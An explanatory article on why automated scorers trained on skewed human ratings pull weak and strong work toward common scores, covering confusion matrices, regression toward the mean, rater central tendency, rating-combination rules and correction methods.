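# Mid-range bias in scorers trained on skewed human ratings: causes, detection and correction

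## What is a learned scorer, and what does mid-range bias look like?

Automated scoring is the use of computer programs to mark work that people would otherwise mark, such as school essays, short exam answers and recordings of language learners reading aloud. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from early essay graders, which relied on hand-built features of the text, through systems that learn from marked examples, to large language models that score from written instructions. Texas already runs a scoring engine on its state school tests and sends responses the engine scores with low confidence to human raters. Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* discusses ways to keep the share scored by humans at 25%.

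Most current systems are learned scorers, which are models meant to give a piece of work the same score human raters would. They tend to score the weakest work too high and the strongest work too low, so their scores are less spread out than the human ones. This is called mid-range bias, and it can be severe even when a scorer's overall agreement with human raters looks good.

### Rubrics, raters and rated examples

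Human marking usually starts from a rubric, a written description of what work at each score looks like. ASAP 2.0, a public collection of argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, has a rubric with six levels, where a 6 shows "clear and consistent mastery" and a 1 has "severe flaws" (quoted in Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026, *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*). Speech can be marked the same way. In speechocean762, a collection of English sentences read aloud by native Mandarin speakers, a sentence earns 9 or 10 for accuracy if it has no obvious mispronunciation, and 5 or 6 if it has many mispronunciations but is still understandable.

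Raters then apply the rubric to real work. In *speechocean762* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 250 speakers each read 20 sentences, and five experts independently scored every recording after listening to it at least three times. The result is a rated set, a collection of pieces of work that each have one or more human scores.

A trained scorer is a model fitted to human scores. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested one that started as a general language model. Each of its 480 training examples contained the rubric, the essay question, the essay, and the human score as a number such as 3.5. Training adjusted the model until its output came close to those numbers.

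A prompted scorer is a general language model that receives the rubric and the piece of work but has not been fitted to human scores for the task. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) told each model to act as an expert essay rater, gave it the official ASAP 2.0 rubric and one essay, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence reason. This difference from a trained scorer matters for explaining mid-range bias, because only the trained scorer could have learned from its examples how often raters gave each score.

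### Why most ratings bunch together

Rated sets are seldom balanced. Rangel and Davalos drew a random sample of 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, and Pu and colleagues give counts for the full public set of 17,307 scored essays from which the sample comes:

| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in the sample | 79 | 267 | 372 | 210 | 62 | 10 |
| Essays in the full set | 1,252 | 4,723 | 6,280 | 3,926 | 970 | 156 |

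Essays scored 2, 3 or 4 make up 85% of the sample, and there are about 37 essays with a 3 for every essay with a 6. The full set has nearly the same proportions, so the imbalance comes from the collection, not from chance in sampling. Ratings like these are called skewed because a few levels, usually the middle ones, hold most of the examples. The lowest and highest levels, called the extremes, are usually the rarest.

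The main reason is that a collection of ordinary student work contains good, middling and bad work in the proportions students produce, and few teenagers write an essay that meets a description like "outstanding critical thinking". The shape of the score distribution therefore depends on who sat the test. Gayed used a public collection of essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Raters placed 61.2% of the essays by German speakers in the top of three bands and 1.4% in the bottom one. For Japanese speakers the figures were 17.1% and 21.2%.

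Raters may also make the lowest and highest scores rarer by avoiding them, a habit called central tendency. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a rater inconsistency, along with severity and leniency. Nobody can tell from the counts alone how much of the skew comes from the writers and how much from the raters.

Ratings don't always cluster in the middle of the scale. In *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026) sorted speechocean762 scores into five bands: Excellent, Good, Average, Bad and Worst. Over 80% of the training labels fell into Good or Excellent, and the lowest bands were almost empty. Much of this concentration arises because the labels cover individual words and speech sounds (phonemes) as well as whole sentences, and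 even a weak reader gets most sounds right. Zhang and colleagues report that sentence scores run from 3 to 10 while most word and phoneme scores lie between 8 and 10, since one badly pronounced word can lower a sentence's score without affecting the scores of its other words.

A scorer that drifts toward the common scores in such a set will overrate poor pronunciation but score good pronunciation almost correctly. The bias is called "mid-range" because the common scores are usually in the middle of the scale, but it pulls scores toward the common range wherever that lies.

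### Reading a confusion matrix

The bias is easiest to see in a confusion matrix, which counts every combination of human and model score. Gayed ran the trained scorer on 12,100 TOEFL essays and compared its output with the low, medium and high bands from ETS, which runs the exam. Each row below holds the essays that ETS placed in one band, and the columns show where the model placed them.

| ETS band | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total |
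|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 (57.6%) | 562 (42.3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 1,330 |
| Medium | 268 (4.1%) | 5,579 (84.9%) | 721 (11.0%) | 6,568 |
| High | 0 (0.0%) | 1,134 (27.0%) | 3,068 (73.0%) | 4,202 |
| Total | 1,034 | 7,275 | 3,791 | 12,100 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right counts the essays on which the model and ETS agreed. The model matched ETS on 84.9% of the medium essays, 73.0% of the high ones and 57.6% of the low ones, so it was least accurate on the smallest band. Everything off the diagonal is an error, and the column shows its direction. The model scored 562 of the 1,330 low essays as medium, and 1,134 of the 4,202 high essays as medium. It placed only two essays in the collection two bands away from the human judgement.

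A model can only score an essay in the lowest band too high and one in the highest band too low, so errors at the ends of a bounded scale point toward the middle whatever their cause. The band totals are more informative. ETS rated 6,568 essays medium (54.3%) and the model rated 7,275 medium (60.1%). The model rated fewer essays low than ETS did (8.5% against 11.0%) and fewer high (31.3% against 34.7%). Relative to the ETS ratings, it moved more essays into the medium band than out of it, with 562 going from low to medium and 268 the other way, and 1,134 going from high to medium and 721 the other way.

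### Mid-range bias, harshness and random error

Mid-range bias is a systematic pull of predicted scores toward the common range, so weak work scores too high and strong work scores too low. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) separates this kind of error from others in human raters, using three scales that run from accurate to random, from harsh to lenient, and from central to extreme. These scales can also describe errors in models.

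Harshness or leniency shifts every score in one direction. A lenient model would have raised the scores of TOEFL essays in all bands, but the model Gayed tested lowered the scores of more than a quarter of the high-band essays. Rangel and Davalos point out that subtracting a constant corrects a uniform shift but not a pull toward the middle.

Random error moves scores up or down regardless of where the work falls on the scale. If a program copied the ETS bands and then moved a fixed share of essays, chosen at random, into a neighbouring band, the medium band would shrink. It holds more essays than the other two combined, so it would lose more than it gained. In the TOEFL result, the medium band grew by 707 essays, which random errors of this kind could not have caused.

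Mid-range bias is different from the "mid-range degradation" described in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), in which scorers make most of their mistakes on middling answers and do well on fully right or fully wrong ones. That is close to the reverse of the pattern in the TOEFL table.

Extreme scores are few, but they matter because they often decide who fails a course, gets extra help, or wins a place or a distinction. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three prompted models mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. They found that the models gave the weakest work about 11.6 points too many out of 100 and First-class work about 11.9 too few. UK degree classes are ten points wide between the pass mark of 40 and 70, where a First begins, so an error of that size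 would turn a 75 into a 63 and the student would lose the First.

### Terms for measuring and correcting the bias

One measure of how far a scorer compresses the scale is the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's scores (their typical distance from their average) divided by that of the human scores. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and anything lower means compression. Among the 18 models with publicly available weights that Rangel and Davalos tested, the median ratio was 0.62.

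The calibration slope is how much the average predicted score rises when the human score rises by one point, and here too 1 means no compression. In the same experiment, the models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that human raters scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6. The average prediction therefore rose by 1.85 over five points of human score, a slope of about 0.37. The slope is lower than the spread ratio because model scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the human score, which increases the spread but not the slope. On a graph of average predicted score against human score, a shallow slope typically puts predictions above the line of perfect agreement at the low end and below it at the high end. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found this pattern in clinical scoring on a scale from 0 to 5.

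Published results more often use an aggregate metric, a single number computed over all examples, so common scores dominate it. Two such metrics are the share of essays on which model and human agree exactly and quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the standard agreement measure in automated scoring, which penalises disagreements by their squared size and corrects for chance agreement. A macro average computes a metric separately at each score level and averages the results, so rare levels count as much as common ones. On the TOEFL essays, the model's overall accuracy is 77.8%, while the macro average of its accuracies on the three score bands is 71.8%. The gap comes from the low band, which holds 11% of the essays but gets a third of the weight in the macro average.

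Shrinkage is the pull toward the average that comes from predicting scores with imperfect information. A model that cannot tell whether an essay deserves a 5 or a 6 will make smaller errors on average by leaning toward the more common score, so some compression can arise without any fault in the software.

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a finished model's scores using a small set of human-scored examples, without retraining. Rangel and Davalos, for instance, used as few as 25 human-scored essays to find where each level of the human scale begins on a model's output, then applied those boundaries to the remaining essays.

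## Why does training on skewed ratings pull predictions toward the common scores?

Training usually minimises the squared difference between a scorer's predictions and the human scores. When the scorer has imperfect information about the work, this compresses its predictions into a narrower range than the human scores. The skew in the ratings determines where the predictions cluster and how far they fall short of the extreme scores.

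### Squared error favours averages

Suppose human raters gave seven essays a 3 and three a 5, but the model finds nothing in the text that separates the two groups, so it gives all ten the same prediction. Predicting 3 produces a total squared error of 12, and predicting 5 produces 28. The lowest possible total, 8.4, comes from predicting 3.6, the average of the ten human scores. The same holds for every group of essays that look alike to the model. Given enough examples, a model trained on squared error therefore predicts the average human score of all the essays that look like the one it is scoring, which statisticians call the conditional mean.

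Averages vary less than the scores that go into them. In the example, the human scores run from 3 to 5, while the prediction is always 3.6. Across a whole collection, the variance of the human scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is the sum of the variance of the predictions and the variance that remains among essays the model cannot tell apart. R² is the predictions' share of that total, so the spread ratio is the square root of R². When R² is 0.6, the spread ratio is 0.77.

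The calibration slope is lower still. For a conditional mean it equals R² itself, because the covariance between predictions and human scores is the same as the variance of the predictions. If the average prediction rises in a straight line with the human score, then work that humans scored y receives on average

μ + R² × (y − μ)

where μ is the mean human score. At an R² of 0.6, work two points above the mean gets a prediction only 1.2 points above it. The shortfall grows with distance from the mean, so it is largest at the extremes.

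The effect also occurs outside marking. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021) found that models estimating household wealth from satellite images overstate the wealth of poor areas and understate that of rich ones. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) note in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* that wealth models with an R² near 0.80 still compress the range of their predictions. If predicted wealth rises by 0.8 points for each point of actual wealth, an aid programme that raised wealth by 10 index points would appear to have raised it by 8.

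Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, proved that compressing imperfect predictions toward the mean can always lower their expected squared error if the errors are unrelated to the true value. Multiplying each prediction's distance from the mean by 1 − c lowers the expected squared error for any c between 0 and (2 − 2R²)/(2 − R²), where R² is the share of variance that the original predictions explain. At an R² of 0.5, the upper limit is 0.67, and the error is lowest when c is half of that.

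Lee and Chen also measured the effect in simulated data, with 100 examples for training and 100 for testing. On the test examples of a simple linear problem, the calibration slope was 0.61 for kernel ridge regression (a method that fits smooth curves), 0.44 for the lasso (a penalised linear model), 0.32 for XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees, each correcting the last) and 0.25 for a random forest (an average of many trees). They then constrained kernel ridge regression so that its average prediction was correct both above and below the mean. This raised its slope to 0.88, but its typical error rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

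XGBoost's slope on its 100 training examples was 0.98, so a check on those examples would have found almost no compression. The model had fitted them nearly perfectly, including their random error, but had much less information about new cases. Random forests compress predictions even for the examples they trained on. *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, a 2020 paper, found this in synthetic data with no random error. A learning method can therefore compress predictions more than is optimal given imperfect information.

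### Right for each score given, low for each top score deserved

Researchers disagree about whether to call this a bias. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes a neural network that underestimated the largest values and overestimated the smallest, and argues that this "is not a bias, but the consequence of regression towards the mean". Lee and Chen call the same pattern a systematic bias.

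A model that predicts the conditional mean can be right on average at every predicted score and still score the best essays too low. Among the essays it scores near 4.8, the human ratings average 4.8. Among the essays that humans rated 6, the model's average score may also be 4.8. Both can be true because the essays the model scores near 4.8 are a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. This is fine for a teacher who wants the best guess about a particular essay, but a student who wrote a 6 has reason to complain.

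Weather and economic forecasters face the same problem when critics judge them only on disasters. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it, which is the best possible forecast. Another reported the same number plus 2.5. Over all outcomes, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the second did better, with 1.61 against 2.12.

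On average, the honest forecast was one third of the actual outcome, as the formula above gives for a mean of 0 and an R² of 1/3. Lerch and colleagues conclude that evaluators should avoid sorting cases by outcome. In marking, sorting by human score is hard to avoid because the harm to students depends on the work they produced. The result still shows that a slope below 1 does not prove that a model has failed to use available information, and that a model can look good on 6s by scoring everything high.

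### How much comes from skew, and how much from noise

Predictions are compressed only when there is noise, meaning anything that stops a model from recovering the human score exactly. Skew in the ratings makes the compression worse at the rare end of the scale. A worked example with the ASAP 2.0 score proportions separates the effect of noise from the effect of skew.

The human scores in the sample of 1,000 essays have a mean of 2.94 and a variance of 1.13. Suppose a model extracts from each essay a signal equal to the human score plus random noise with a variance of 0.75, which gives an R² of 0.6. This noise level is realistic. If the model outputs conditional means, its QWK is about 0.75 before rounding. Rangel and Davalos cite a QWK of 0.745 for agreement between human raters on ASAP 2.0, and 0.78 to 0.80 for models fine-tuned on it.

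Now train the same model on equal numbers of essays at each of the six levels, leaving the noise as it was. The mean of the training scores becomes 3.5 and their variance 2.92. Since the noise is now small relative to the spread of scores, the slope rises from 0.60 to 0.80. These are the average predictions from the best straight-line fit in each case:

| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
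| ASAP 2.0 proportions | 1.78 | 2.38 | 2.98 | 3.58 | 4.18 | 4.78 |
| Equal numbers per level | 1.51 | 2.31 | 3.10 | 3.90 | 4.69 | 5.49 |

With the original proportions, predictions for essays that deserve a 6 are 1.22 points too low. Balancing removes 0.71 of that, and noise accounts for the remaining 0.51. Predictions for essays that deserve a 1 are 0.78 points too high, and balancing removes only 0.27 of that. Balancing helps more with 6s because they are much rarer than 1s in this collection and further from its mean.

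Balancing raises the mean squared error on essays in their original proportions from 0.45 to 0.54, and it makes the model miscalibrated. The balanced model gives 5.49 to essays whose signal is exactly 6, but the straight-line estimate of their human score in the ordinary population is 4.78. Ordinary training does not arrive at the balanced solution because it counts every essay's error equally, and few essays are 6s.

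Some of the noise is in the human scores, and improving the model cannot remove it. If we take 0.745 as the correlation between two independent ratings of the same essay, a model that predicted each essay's true quality exactly would reach an R² of about 0.745 against a single rater. By the same formula, its predictions would average 5.22 for essays that one rater scored 6.

The straight line is an approximation when the scale has only six levels. An exact calculation gives an essay with a signal of 6 in the original population a 17% chance of being a 6, a 55% chance of being a 5 and a 26% chance of being a 4, so the conditional mean is 4.89 instead of 4.78. A model trained on absolute error, which is also common, learns the median of that distribution instead of the mean, and would output 5.

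### The pull is toward common scores, wherever they lie

A formula from the 1950s shows how skew and noise combine. Pettersson and colleagues use it to undo compression, and trace it to Herbert Robbins and Maurice Tweedie. If a signal s is a true value plus normally distributed noise, the best estimate of the true value is

s + (noise variance) × (slope of log p at s)

where p describes how common each value of the signal is. Below the most common value, p is rising, its slope is positive, and the estimate moves up. Above the most common value, the estimate moves down. Since the two quantities multiply, a signal without noise needs no correction however skewed the scores are. A noisy signal needs none at points where all nearby values are equally common. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the straight line μ + R² × (s − μ).

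This is why the pull is mostly upward in a set like speechocean762, where scores are bunched near the top. The formula also shows that balancing the set, with equal numbers at every level, almost removes the pull in the middle of the scale, because p is nearly flat there. The pull remains near the ends, because an essay whose signal is 6 might be a 5 or a 4 but cannot be a 7.

### Scorers that choose a level

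Many scorers treat the score levels as separate categories and choose the most probable one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one level over another equal the strength of the essay's evidence for the first over the second, multiplied by the ratio of their frequencies in training.

The ASAP 2.0 sample has 62 essays scored 5 and 10 scored 6. If an essay's features are three times as likely in a 6 as in a 5, the odds of a 6 against a 5 are 3 × 10 to 62, or 30 to 62. Leaving the other scores aside, the essay has a 67% probability of being a 5, so the scorer outputs 5. It would choose a 6 only if the features were more than 6.2 times as likely in a 6 as in a 5. The scorer needs less evidence to choose a 1 over a 2, because 2s outnumber 1s by only 3.4 to one.

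Choosing the most probable level can do worse on rare scores than averaging. A third of the essays with three-to-one evidence really are 6s, but the scorer gives none of them a 6. In the worked example, where the noise variance is 0.75, a classifier using the same signal would correctly score only 16% of the essays that deserve a 6 and 32% of those that deserve a 1. Training on equal numbers of essays per level would raise both figures to 72%. The classifier trained on the skewed scores still gets the most essays exactly right in the original population.

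*Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that skewed training data affects numerical prediction and classification by the same rule. Training on squared error is equivalent to fitting a bell curve around each prediction, so the model learns how probable each score is, given the input, in the training set. Dividing these probabilities by each score's training frequency and rescaling gives the probabilities for a balanced population. In a classifier, the training frequencies act as a constant added to each level's output before the outputs become probabilities. In ASAP 2.0, a score of 5 is 6.2 times as common as a 6, so its constant is larger by the natural logarithm of 6.2, about 1.8. Ren and colleagues used this rule to design Balanced MSE, a training objective that cancels the effect.

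The rule holds only if a 6 looks the same in both populations. If the few 6s in the training set all came from one school or one essay question, for example, no adjustment for frequency will make the scorer right about other 6s.

### Rare examples are also few examples

So far the scorer has used the true relation between essays and scores, so the pull came only from noise and from how common each score is. A real scorer has to learn that relation, and ten essays are very few for learning what a 6 looks like. Skew therefore harms predictions in two ways. The proportions of scores act as a prior (an expectation held before looking at the essay), and the scarcity of rare scores leaves the model poorly fitted at those levels.

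More data with the same score distribution gives a model more examples of the rare scores but doesn't change the prior. The full ASAP 2.0 set has 156 essays scored 6, nearly sixteen times the 10 in the random sample, but 6s still make up about 1% of the total. Copying the ten 6s until they match the 3s in number would change the prior without adding any information about what good essays look like.

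Scarcity also affects fitting. *Imbalance in Regression Datasets* (2024) points out that parts of the scale with more examples weigh more in the total error, so training favors accuracy there. In the ASAP 2.0 sample, missing every 6 by two points adds 0.04 to the mean squared error, while missing every 3 by half a point adds 0.09.

In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) ran an influential test of how scarcity of examples affects error in image recognition. They used CIFAR-100, which has pictures of 100 unrelated categories of object, and IMDB-WIKI, which has photographs of faces labelled with the person's age. They limited the ages to 0 to 99 so that both collections had 100 labels. They then removed pictures until both had the same skewed counts per label, trained the same kind of neural network on each, and tested both on balanced sets.

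For the object categories, error was higher where there were fewer training examples, with a correlation of −0.76. For ages, the correlation was only −0.47. Yang and colleagues attributed the difference to the order in the labels, because photographs of 41-year-olds help a model recognise 42-year-olds, while photographs of one kind of object may contribute little to recognising another. When they replaced each age's count with a weighted average of the counts around it, the correlation between error and this smoothed density was −0.83.

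Scores are ordered like ages, so the same reasoning should apply to them. If a score's smoothed count is half its own count plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the 1s in the ASAP 2.0 sample have a smoothed count of 106, largely because 267 essays scored 2. The 6s have a smoothed count of 20.5, as only 62 essays scored 5. A scorer should therefore fit the top of the scale worse than the bottom, by a wider margin than the end of the scale alone would imply.

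The age result is suggestive, but it compares only one network on each of two collections, and a smoothed count tends to match a smooth error curve better than a jagged count does. It also cannot separate scarcity from the prior, since both make errors larger at rare ages. The same paper provides better evidence for scarcity by examining the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from a picture before estimating the age. The features for children aged 0 to 6, who were rare, closely resembled those for 30-year-olds, who were among the most common. The features for age 30 were more similar to those for age 1 than to those for age 17. The network had apparently failed to learn what small children look like, and correcting the final estimate for age frequencies would not fully repair that.

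### What later tests found

Later studies confirm that models do worse where labels are sparse, though they don't test the correlation with smoothed density. In *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured an average error of 6.67 years on AgeDB, another set of face photographs, and 10.68 years on its low-density ages. When they made small changes to the trained model's parameters, the error rose much faster on the rare ages than overall, a sign that the model's fit there is fragile.

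The widest test moved away from pictures. Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, trained networks on nine tasks that estimate one physical quantity from the readings of other sensors, repeating each run ten times with different random starting points. They compared the ordinary average error with a balanced error, a macro average over equal-width intervals of the scale. Five of the tasks show how the gap varies. The imbalance ratio divides the density of examples in the middle half of the labels by the density in the tails:

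| Quantity estimated | Imbalance ratio | Balanced error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 2.0 | 1.06 |
| Heart rate | 8.0 | 1.25 |
| Air pollution (PM10 particles) | 12.9 | 4.43 |
| Sideways speed of a racing car (Targa 2014 data) | 16.8 | 1.07 |
| Sideways speed of a racing car (Monterey data) | 41.2 | 3.40 |

Skew alone does not predict how poorly a model will do on rare values. The Targa 2014 data are more imbalanced than the pollution data, but the balanced error on Targa 2014 is barely higher than the ordinary error. For extreme pollution values, the network did little better than a constant guess.

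Noise is probably part of the explanation. To estimate it, Puetz and colleagues found the 20 most similar inputs for each training example and divided the variance of their labels by the variance of all labels. A ratio near 0 means that similar inputs have nearly the same label, and a ratio of 1 means that their labels differ as much as labels in general. For battery charge, the ratio stayed below 0.02 over the whole range. For pollution, it rose from about 0.1 at low levels to more than 3.5 at the highest, and for the Monterey data, it rose from 0.05 in the centre to more than 1 at both ends. Where rare values are also the noisiest, a larger share of the error is noise that no training method can remove.

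Repeating the runs made it possible to look for the effect of scarcity separately from that of the prior. The label proportions are nearly the same in every run, so the prior should pull each run in much the same direction, but a model with too few examples can give different predictions depending on its random start. In all nine tasks, results varied more between runs in intervals with fewer examples, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95. Some of that variation may arise only because intervals with few test cases average out fewer errors. The trend remained under the best correction method for each task, even where that method lowered the average error.

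Some evidence suggests that skewed data harms classifiers mostly through the prior. *A Survey of Learning with Imbalanced Data, Representation Learning and SEP Forecasting* (Moukpe, 2023) describes experiments in which Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained an image classifier in two stages. They let the network learn its internal features from the skewed data, then retrained only the final layer, which turns features into categories, on balanced data. This worked better than balancing both stages, so most of the harm from skew was in the final decision rather than the features.

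That conflicts with what Yang and colleagues found for small children's faces. The difference may come from the tasks, since an ordered scale makes it easy for a network to place rare cases near common ones, or from how few examples the rarest labels had. Counting examples may also not identify the hard cases. Leitao (2026), in *Instance Hardness–Based Relevance for Imbalanced Regression*, argues that when scores cluster around two separate values, rarity cannot be determined from the scores alone, and proposes adding a measure of how hard each example is to learn. For an essay scorer, the practical test is to add real top-level essays while keeping the proportions of each score fixed. Any improvement on 6s would then come from better fitting, because the prior would not have changed.

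## Do the human ratings themselves avoid the extremes?

Extreme scores are rare partly because few people produce very weak or very strong work, and partly because some raters avoid the ends of the scale even when the work deserves them. The two causes need different remedies. If 1% of students write essays that deserve a 6, a larger collection will give the scorer more 6s to learn from. If 3% of students write such essays but raters give a 6 to only a third of them, most of the added top essays will be marked 5. Adjusting for score frequency would make the scorer give more 6s, but it would not change the raters' threshold between a 5 and a 6.

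Researchers also call central tendency "centrality". *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) lists it as "scale shrinkage" among the common errors of human raters.

### Measuring central tendency in a rater

A rater whose scores vary little may be avoiding the extremes, or may have received a batch of similar essays. Researchers separate the two by fitting a statistical model to many raters whose essays overlap. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, used a model that Jin and Wang published in 2018:

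ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − β − α − ω × τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that the rater gives score k. The test taker's ability is θ, the difficulty of the marking criterion is β, and the rater's severity is α. The threshold τ(k) marks the point where an average rater is equally likely to give k or the score below it. Thresholds are negative at the bottom of the scale and positive at the top. Severity shifts all of them in the same direction. The rater's centrality is ω. An ω above 1 pushes the thresholds apart, so a wider range of work receives a middle score, and an ω below 1 pulls them together.

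Eckes and Jin fitted the model to two sets of essays from TestDaF, a German exam for people applying to German universities. Raters scored each essay on several criteria, using a four-level scale.

| | 307 test takers, 18 raters | 206 test takers, 12 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality (ω) of individual raters | 0.69 to 1.44 | 0.80 to 1.32 |
| Standard deviation of a rater's scores | 0.54 to 1.10 | 0.77 to 1.01 |
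| Correlation between centrality and severity | −0.52 | −0.11 |
| Average change in a test taker's rank when the model includes centrality | 4.0 places | 3.6 places |
| Largest change in rank | 24 places | 15 places |

The estimates for the 12 raters are more reliable than those for the 18, because nearly all of the 12 gave 270 scores, while the most central of the 18, at 1.44, gave only 60. The differences in centrality affect how often a rater gives the top score. If an average rater is equally likely to give an essay from the set of 206 the top score or the one below, that rater gives it the top score 48% of the time. By the formula, a rater who is as severe as the average rater would do so 29% of the time with a centrality of 1.32 and 61% with a centrality of 0.80.

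The effect on most test takers was small. Ability estimates with and without the centrality parameter correlated above 0.99 in both sets and differed most for very strong and very weak writers. If a course had admitted the top 20 of the 307, three people would have lost their places because the model ignored centrality. Eckes and Jin add that a four-level scale leaves little room for central tendency, and that Jin and Wang found a fairly strong effect on rankings with a six-level scale.

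These estimates show that some raters avoid the extremes more than others, but not how much the whole group avoids them. The model needs a reference point, and Eckes and Jin had no expert rater to provide one, so they set the average centrality to 1. If all 18 raters had been equally reluctant to give the top score, this would have appeared in the model as a high top threshold, and every rater would have had a centrality of 1.

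Raters' inconsistency is a larger source of error than central tendency. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed five years of essays from a large exam. They estimated that raters typically moved a grade by 2 points on a 50-point scale, and that 10% of essays received a score at least 5 points away from their actual quality. Most of this error came from inconsistency rather than steady habits. Inconsistency also contributes to mid-range bias, because it adds the noise that causes shrinkage.

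### Simpler signs of central tendency

Fitting the full model takes statistical expertise, so testing programmes often look for simpler signs of rater centrality. Jin and Eckes, in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, tested four such signs on simulated data from 25 raters whose true centrality ranged from 0.17 to 3.69.

The standard deviation of a rater's scores worked well, and its correlation with true centrality averaged between −0.84 and −0.96, but it needs a representative sample of work for each rater. The correlation between a rater's expected scores and the differences between actual and expected scores worked slightly better. It is negative for a rater with strong central tendency, who scores strong work lower than the model predicts and weak work higher. The spread of each rater's thresholds worked about as well.

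The fourth statistic, infit, was an unreliable sign of central tendency. It measures how far a rater's scores depart from the model's predictions, and many analysts have read a low value as a sign of central tendency. Jin and Eckes tested three sizes of gap in difficulty between the marking criteria. Infit's average correlation with true centrality was −0.71 with the smallest gap, close to zero with the middle one and +0.60 with the largest. If all criteria are about equally hard, a rater who gives middle marks for everything looks too predictable. If some are much harder than others, the predicted scores vary while the rater's do not, so the same rater looks erratic.

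### How two ratings become one label

High-stakes exams typically have at least two raters score each essay, and add another if the scores are too far apart, usually by more than one point. Raters can usually meet this standard by staying in the middle of the scale. If one rater gave every essay a 3 and the other gave scores in the ASAP 2.0 proportions, their scores would be within one point of each other on 85% of essays.

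The programme then has to turn two scores into one. If one rater gives a 6 and the other a 5, the average is 5.5, which a scorer may see as 5.5, 6 or 5 depending on the rounding. Another common rule takes the higher score. The choice changes how many extreme labels a scorer sees. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of giving a strong essay a 6 and otherwise gives it a 5, and a 60% chance of giving a weak essay a 1 and otherwise gives it a 2:

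| Rule | Strong essay labelled 6 | Weak essay labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | 60% | 60% |
| Average, half points kept | 36% | 36% |
| Average, half points rounded up | 84% | 36% |
| Higher of the two scores | 84% | 36% |

Rounding up the average of two ratings gives the same result as taking the higher one whenever the raters are at most one point apart. Both rules raise the share of top scores and lower the share of bottom scores. Rounding down would do the reverse.

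Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, tested how the rule affects a scorer's reported quality. They used the original ASAP collection, an older set of school essays on eight questions, or prompts, each with its own scale. For six of the prompts they trained scorers on the higher of the two human scores, on the mean and on the sum. These are the QWK values for gradient boosting, the best of their three learning methods overall:

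| Prompt | Higher score | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| 4 | 0.765 | 0.774 | 0.808 |
| 5 | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| 6 | 0.796 | 0.793 | 0.855 |
| 7 | 0.735 | 0.768 | 0.778 |

Summing the two ratings gave the highest QWK on every prompt. On prompt 3, it lifted the scorer over 0.70, a common minimum for accepting an automated scorer, although the raters' judgements were the same in all three versions. Doewes and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer scale. But a sum is twice the mean, and doubling all scores leaves QWK unchanged, so the gain probably comes from keeping the half points that are lost when the mean is rounded. On prompt 1, unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches, fell from 0.502 with the higher score to 0.347 with the sum.

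On a summed scale from 2 to 12, an essay gets a 12 only if both raters give it a 6. The top level is therefore rarer than under the other rules, so a higher QWK here does not mean more extreme labels. Summing does distinguish an essay that one rater gave a 6 from one that neither did, and a scorer can learn from that difference.

### What a scorer learns from compressed labels

A scorer trained on human ratings learns to predict those ratings, including the effects of the raters' habits. Using data from a large writing assessment, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues concluded in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* that automated scores may replicate effects such as severity and centrality when the training ratings contain them.

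When raters pull their scores toward the mean, they add to the shrinkage caused by the scorer's imperfect information. Suppose raters move every score a fifth of the way toward the ASAP 2.0 mean of 2.94. Essays that deserve a 6 then have labels averaging 5.39. If a scorer reaches an R² of 0.6 against these labels, its predictions for those essays average 4.41, compared with 4.78 if the raters had marked accurately. The predictions are 1.59 points too low, but only 0.98 points below the labels.

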